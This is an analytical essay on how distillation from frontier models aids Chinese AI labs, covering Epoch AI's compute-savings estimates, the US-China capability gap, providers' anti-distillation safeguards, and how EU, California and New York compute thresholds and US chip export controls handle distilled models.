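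Access to someone else's model can only partly replace a lab's own chips. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating attempts takes up most of the computing in reinforcement learning. A lab can buy or steal examples to start from, but it has to generate these attempts itself. Another lab's model could still grade them, as DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that this helps much, because such grades are noisy and grading with a model as expensive as Anthropic's Fable would cost too much.

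The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher. Replacing Gemini's traces with R1's improved s1, but Lambert reports that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. A smaller, less obvious model often works better, and a new teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse. Researchers can't yet reliably predict which teacher will work best, so a lab that obtains a frontier model's outputs still has to do research to use them.

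People also disagree about whether a student can overtake its teacher. Interconnected, a technology blog whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, says that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher, and suggests that allowing some distillation might help keep a competitor behind. Lambert gives a counterexample in Interconnects, where he writes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. Imitation alone probably limits a student to near its teacher's level, but labs rarely stop at imitation, and a student that is then trained with reinforcement learning doesn't have that limit.

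### Epoch AI's estimate of the savings

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tries to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. It starts from the gap in spending: in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined.

To close such a gap, a poorer lab needs something that helps it more than it helps richer labs. New algorithms don't obviously do that, because testing them takes a lot of compute and richer labs can hire more of the best researchers. Published ideas help both sides. Distillation is the best candidate, since a frontier lab has no stronger outside model to learn from.

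Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes computing several times more effective. If the factor is k, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to 10/k, so a factor of three would leave a gap of about 3.3 and a factor of five a gap of 2. The evidence for k is thin:

- Judging by R1's Qwen students, distillation saved several times the pretraining computing on GPQA Diamond and hundreds of times or more on mathematics. Such a large difference suggests that the result depends mostly on the choice of test.
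- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its training involved more than distillation, so six is an upper limit for distillation's contribution.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but the smaller models do worse on some other tests, especially those that depend on recalling facts.

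The first comparison counts pretraining compute, the second tokens and the third parameters, and Epoch AI admits that it isn't clear how they translate into overall savings. The essay also wrongly says that R1's students learned from its full probability distributions. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on ordinary text, which makes the example more relevant, because text is what a customer of a closed model can get.

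Distillation requires little data. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples at about 5,000 tokens each come to 4 billion tokens. If MiniMax made 10 million exchanges with Claude at 10,000 tokens each, it may have taken 100 billion. Lambert estimates in Interconnects that MiniMax and Moonshot together took 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

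The volumes that Anthropic alleges are large enough to matter, but Epoch AI doubts that distillation makes up for the whole tenfold gap. Distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, frontier labs can withhold their best models, and the poorer lab still has to pay for its own reinforcement learning.

### Is distillation the core of Chinese development?

The US security agencies called distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' AI work. Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher, think this greatly overstates its importance. Millidge says his own company, Zyphra, also distils from other models. Both men have practical experience, but they work in a part of the industry that benefits from freely available model outputs.

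In a June 2026 essay, Millidge describes distilled data as a way to start up a reasoning model, with the large gains coming later, when the model is trained on problems with checkable answers. A lab without a teacher model could have its own model attempt each problem many times and fine-tune it on the correct attempts, which would take some extra compute. In Millidge's experience, the harder problems are building varied practice tasks, keeping the model from exploiting loopholes in them, and checking answers reliably, and a teacher's traces solve none of these.

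He adds that American labs get comparable data by paying experts to write out solutions, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Interconnected, however, found no full-fledged data industry in China, and one research team said that local suppliers' work was too poor to use. Its author expects such an industry to grow if distillation becomes impossible, because supplying data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter.

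Lambert argues that distillation accounts for a smaller share of what a model gains after pretraining than it did when R1 appeared, because labs have since expanded reinforcement learning. At that time, fine-tuning accounted for much of the gain, so a good set of distilled examples helped a lot. He still thinks distillation is useful when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. A first batch of answers from frontier models can get training started there, but "a ton of work" remains before a model performs like Kimi K3.

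Much of this depends on how replaceable the starting examples are. R1-Zero shows that they are clearly replaceable in mathematics. The public evidence that they are replaceable is much weaker for long tasks with software tools, and most of the exchanges Anthropic reported concerned tools and coding. If a model almost never completes such a task, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward, and a modest number of good examples could save months. Distillation would then be a valuable shortcut in some fields, which is more than Millidge's argument suggests but well short of the agencies' "critical core".

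Interconnected also argues that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they lack data, while labs inside large technology companies have less need to distil. Anthropic later accused Alibaba, a large technology company, of distillation, which is evidence against this argument if the attribution is right.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The usual measure of the gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index was new, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete.

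Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 give these leaders at four points in time:

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | 7.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 10.7 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 |

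SCSP gives a gap of about 9 points for November 2025, using an older version of the index. Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results come in, so past gaps can change by a point or two. SCSP's figures of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3 are close to those in the table. Two strong Chinese models released in August, Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) and a new DeepSeek V4 Pro (155.2), scored below Kimi K3. The data don't cover the American models released in the autumn.

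Kimi K3 was four to five months behind the frontier. In mid-July it scored above GPT-5.3 Codex, released in early February, but below GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early March. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI separately calculated that open-weight models from any country trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points between January and May 2026.

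Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025 (quoted in Business Today 2026). But on Epoch AI's index, the gap in early March was about 10 points, and every leading model since 2023 has been American. The two reports evidently use different measures, and a small percentage lead on one score can hide a large difference on harder tasks. The policy researcher Kyle Chan gave an assessment closer to Epoch AI's when he testified to Congress in April that China's top models lagged by "several months or more" (Chan).

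Even Epoch AI's figures may understate the frontier labs' lead. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for well-known tests. The index also leaves out unreleased models that frontier labs use internally.

Distillation may not have caused the narrowing in mid-2026. Chinese labs were also improving their own methods, and a single strong release such as Kimi K3 can halve the gap. Moonshot had made millions of exchanges with Claude by February 2026, according to Anthropic, yet its best model was further behind the leader in April than in November. Perhaps the gap would have grown even more without those exchanges. Only Moonshot could test this, by training the same model without Claude's outputs, and it has little reason to publish the result.

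### Hidden traces, blocked accounts and withheld models

Frontier labs have tried several ways of making distillation harder, the simplest of which is hiding the reasoning trace. OpenAI did this from the start. Google stopped showing Gemini's traces after researchers had built on them, and Lambert suggests in Interconnects that it probably feared distillation. Hiding traces helps because data without the original reasoning is very hard to train on, according to Lambert, but he adds that labs extract the reasoning by using the API in ways its provider didn't intend.

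Blocking accounts is difficult because a large campaign can look like ordinary use. SCSP repeats Anthropic's figure of almost 25,000 accounts for the Alibaba campaign. Its 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days average about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The campaign also began two months after Anthropic publicly described its detection systems. The safeguards may have improved since then, given the delays later reported at Z.AI and Moonshot.

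A provider can also try to alter its answers so that they stay useful to customers but are less useful for training a student model. Anthropic says it is working on such safeguards. Teachers' outputs sometimes harm students by accident, so a provider may be able to cause this harm on purpose. But s1 learned well from traces that were wrong almost half the time, which suggests that small flaws won't be enough. Larger flaws would annoy paying customers.

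Withholding a model is the most effective defence against distillation, but also the most costly. A lab can offer its strongest model only to selected customers or inside its own products, but it then loses sales from everyone else who wants to build on the model. In February 2026 Lambert predicted in Interconnects that no leading lab would risk giving up its API. Interconnected expects that even a complete cut-off would only temporarily set back the labs that rely on distillation. Those labs can also distill from open-weight models, which are now strong enough to serve as teachers and whose full reasoning traces anyone can read.

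### Customers and prices

A lead of four or five months matters a lot to a customer who needs the best model, but much less to one who wants a competent assistant for routine work. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so hosting companies compete on price and don't have to recover the cost of developing it. Frontier labs do have to recover their development costs, and Epoch AI says research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable.

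Chinese labs may not all be aiming for the most capable model. Epoch AI suggests that they could settle on a different balance between capability and price, and Lambert writes in Interconnects that Chinese models are priced below their competitors. Chinese models are also among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter usage is a skewed sample, since most people who use Claude don't go through it.

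Distillation probably helped some of these models become good enough to sell, but they are cheap at least as much because their developers released the weights. Investors have still acted as if the frontier labs' lead has value. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to MeriTalk, despite claims that year that R1 had shown such spending was unnecessary.

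## What distillation does to controls based on computing power

Compute governance regulates AI through computing power, mainly in two ways. Some laws impose duties on developers once the compute used to train a model passes a threshold, and export controls limit the chips that developers in other countries can get. Distillation creates problems for both, because a student model can stay far below a threshold that its teacher exceeded, and a company short of chips can benefit from training already done on someone else's chips.

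### How far below the thresholds the cheap models were

Laws measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplications. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

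The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways to estimate the total. The first multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually achieve. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned s1 on 16 H100s for 26 minutes. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, so at an assumed 40% utilisation the run took

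16 × 1,560 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or a millionth of the EU threshold.

The second method, for ordinary large language models, is 6 × parameters × training tokens. s1's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, has 32.5 billion parameters. Alibaba gives the size of the Qwen2.5 training set as up to 18 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about

6 × 32.5 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The table adds DeepSeek's larger distillation run and Epoch AI's estimates for R1 and o1.

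| Training | FLOP | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| s1's fine-tuning | 10¹⁹ | 0.0001% |
| One pass through DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, 32-billion-parameter student | 8 × 10²⁰ | 0.008% |
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| R1, including its base model | 4 × 10²⁴ | 40% |
| o1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 400% |

The o1 figure is speculative because Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little computing power for the later training. If that is right, the first well-known reasoning model exceeded the EU threshold, but the model that matched it in mathematics a few months later did not.

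Training also gets cheaper for reasons other than distillation, and those are enough to explain R1's low total. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, which is tenfold in 20 months. Some of the saving comes from better hardware, which doesn't reduce the FLOP count, but more and more followers will still fall below a fixed threshold over time. Distillation gives followers a much cheaper route as soon as they have a decent base model.

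### What the European rules count

Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers who start from existing weights must count the compute that produced them. Developers must also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, including text they later discard. But they can leave out the compute used to generate public synthetic data and to train any "parent" model used in distillation.

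The rules therefore count Qwen's pretraining compute toward s1's total, but not Gemini's. They also exclude the compute Gemini used to write the 59,029 traces, because the s1 team published its data. Including it would barely change the total of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a token takes about a third of the compute needed to train on one, so a teacher using 37 billion parameters per token, as R1 does, would have needed under 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to write all the traces. Gemini's size is secret, and such secrecy would make the rule on generated data awkward to apply to any closed teacher.

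One reasonable argument for leaving out the teacher's training is that counting it could have put s1 in the same legal class as a frontier model because of 1,000 mostly mathematical examples. Many small models trained partly on AI-written text could have ended up there too. But with the teacher's training excluded, the compute total no longer reflects where much of a student's ability came from.

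The s1 team would probably have no duties as a provider. The European Commission treats someone who modifies another company's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model. As a rough test, it asks whether the extra training used more than a third of the original compute. For Qwen2.5-32B, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 100,000 times what s1 used. One training pass over DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would use about 1/1,500 of that limit. Training a model of this size on the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have taken from Claude would use only 2 × 10²² FLOP, a sixtieth of the limit. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit, and its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

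The Commission can still designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This is the most promising way to bring a strong distilled model under the rules, but the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of "the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A distilled model that matches last year's best model might not qualify, even though the same abilities were enough to cover the earlier model. The guidelines also aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

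### California's law and New York's deleted clause

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't mention a teacher model's compute. A "frontier developer" must also have used, or intend to use, that much compute itself, so a small team that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model apparently acquires no duties. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

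The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models made from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation" if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). That version defined the technique as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

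An amendment removed the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word.

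New York lost less than this might suggest, because the clause's $5 million minimum would have excluded cheap projects anyway. At $3 per H100-hour, $5 million buys about 1.7 million chip-hours, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is two-thirds of the compute used to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B. The clause might have covered a large company distilling its own flagship model into a cheaper product, or a very large campaign to distil a competitor's model, but not a university group training on a thousand reasoning traces.

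All three laws are good at covering the first developer of a capability but can miss developers who copy it. This is partly deliberate. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The first developer usually encounters a new danger first and can use its test results to warn everyone else. This works less well if another developer copies the capability within months and releases the weights without similar tests. The legislature also noted that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

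Lowering the thresholds would help only with larger followers. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover R1 and Qwen2.5-32B, but one low enough to cover s1's fine-tuning would also cover a vast number of harmless projects. To reach distilled models, regulators would have to test what models can do or place more duties on whoever releases the base model. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that a rule covers them and whether outsiders can check. A rule based on compute does fairly well on both criteria, but one based on distillation does badly on the second because outsiders rarely see a company's training data.

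### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that American companies build against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is plausible because a student model learns from the examples it receives, and coding and mathematics traces contain few refusals. Some protections, such as software that screens requests and staff who close abusive accounts, are separate from the teacher model, so training on its outputs can't transfer them.

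Anthropic doesn't report testing this, though, and a teacher model that refuses dangerous requests gives the student no dangerous answers to copy. The student mostly gains general skill at reasoning, coding or using tools, which it can combine with whatever harmful knowledge it absorbed in pretraining. The danger therefore depends heavily on the base model and on any safety training the student's developer adds.

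Open release spreads capabilities whether or not anyone copied a closed model first. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run it without outside monitoring, fine-tune it to stop refusing requests, and train other models on its outputs. Within weeks of R1's release, the startup Prime Intellect used it to produce SYNTHETIC-1, a public set of 1.4 million reasoning examples, according to Jack Clark in *Import AI 399*. The startup didn't need disguised accounts to get R1's outputs, because DeepSeek had released the model under a permissive licence. Clark had written in January 2025 that R1's release guaranteed proliferation.

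This is a strong reply to the idea that blocking covert distillation would contain dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't remove the concern about timing. If distillation lets an open-weight model reach a given level of capability several months sooner, governments and companies have several months less to prepare for what people can do with it.

### The argument over chip controls after R1

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China so that Chinese developers have less compute. Many commentators concluded from R1 that these controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be accelerating Chinese progress, by pushing engineers to use limited resources more efficiently, while reducing American companies' sales.

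Amodei replied that greater efficiency is no reason to drop the controls, because it also helps whoever has more chips. Suppose a new method doubles training efficiency. A company could get a $10 million model for $5 million, but in practice it keeps spending $10 million and gets a better model. If both sides adopt the method, the side with ten times the chips still has ten times the effective compute. Epoch AI points out that some methods even widen the gap, because their benefits grow with scale. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, similarly argues that efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of capability and lets those with the most compute go further.

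Amodei also thought that R1 was less surprising than it looked. He reasoned that costs were falling fourfold a year and V3 was perhaps a factor of two behind the best American models, so V3 could have cost an eighth as much as a year-old American model and still have been on trend. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth about $1 billion. Some had been legal to export when Nvidia sold them, and others still were. In Amodei's view, the controls were designed to keep China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most powerful systems of 2026 and 2027 to need, rather than to keep it from getting tens of thousands.

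Amodei runs a company that benefits when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but his central argument, a reply to the claim that R1 proved chips no longer matter, doesn't depend on his motives. He also predicted that several companies would be able to produce good reasoning models only for a short time, while reinforcement learning was still cheap. That prediction has held up less well. Chinese labs fell further behind until the spring of 2026, but Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap again.

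The bigger limitation is that Amodei explicitly set aside the reports of distillation. In his reply, he assumes that both sides can use a new method, but distilling a frontier model mainly helps the side that is behind.

### Borrowing someone else's compute

Export controls restrict the sale of chips, but developers abroad can still benefit from those chips by training on text that a model running on them produces. R1's additional training took 147,000 H800 hours, or at most about 2 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% utilisation. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model acquired much of R1's mathematical ability for 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per pass through the examples. Training the student took under 1% of the compute used to develop that ability. DeepSeek owned both models, but a developer that distils an American lab's model benefits from chips it might not be allowed to buy.

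Anthropic concludes that distillation undermines export controls but also strengthens the case for them, because distilling on a large scale requires advanced chips. It adds that observers who don't know about the campaigns mistake progress made through distillation for proof that the controls don't work.

Chip controls can slow a company that distils, but they can't do much to stop the distillation itself. Training a model of Qwen2.5-32B's size on 100 billion tokens takes about 14,000 H100-hours, or roughly $40,000 at $3 an hour. Even if a much larger student cost a hundred times as much, the total would be about $4 million, which a well-funded company can afford. The controls can have more effect on the work before and after distillation, because a follower needs chips to pretrain a good base model and again to run reinforcement learning.

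### The test of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting them in data centres outside China. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit their access to large amounts of this computing power by requiring licences.

The first report that restrictions on both compute and distillation were having an effect came a week later. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November but had fallen behind, according to a Reuters account carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The same person said that Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new rule could push the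 release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely.

All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the claim about safeguards comes from only one. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters. People close to a late product may prefer to blame foreign restrictions. The planned month also wasn't over when Reuters published on 26 November. Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete cut-off, which a licensing rule might not produce. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times larger.

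The delay began before the rule took effect, and the rule had been in force for only a week, so it can't explain much of the delay. If the account is accurate, the safeguards were already slowing Z.AI before the rule could. That would be evidence that Z.AI depended on American models' outputs for at least part of its training, and that replacing them takes time.

Some separate evidence suggests that the rule is reducing demand. The Business Times also reports that data centres in Asia are approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip has fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19. A loss of Chinese customers would explain both, although prices can also fall for other reasons.

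Safeguards against distillation and the new rule on renting chips probably reinforce each other. A lab that can't use a teacher model's examples needs extra compute to produce its own, so the safeguards increase a Chinese lab's need for chips just as the rule makes chips harder to rent.
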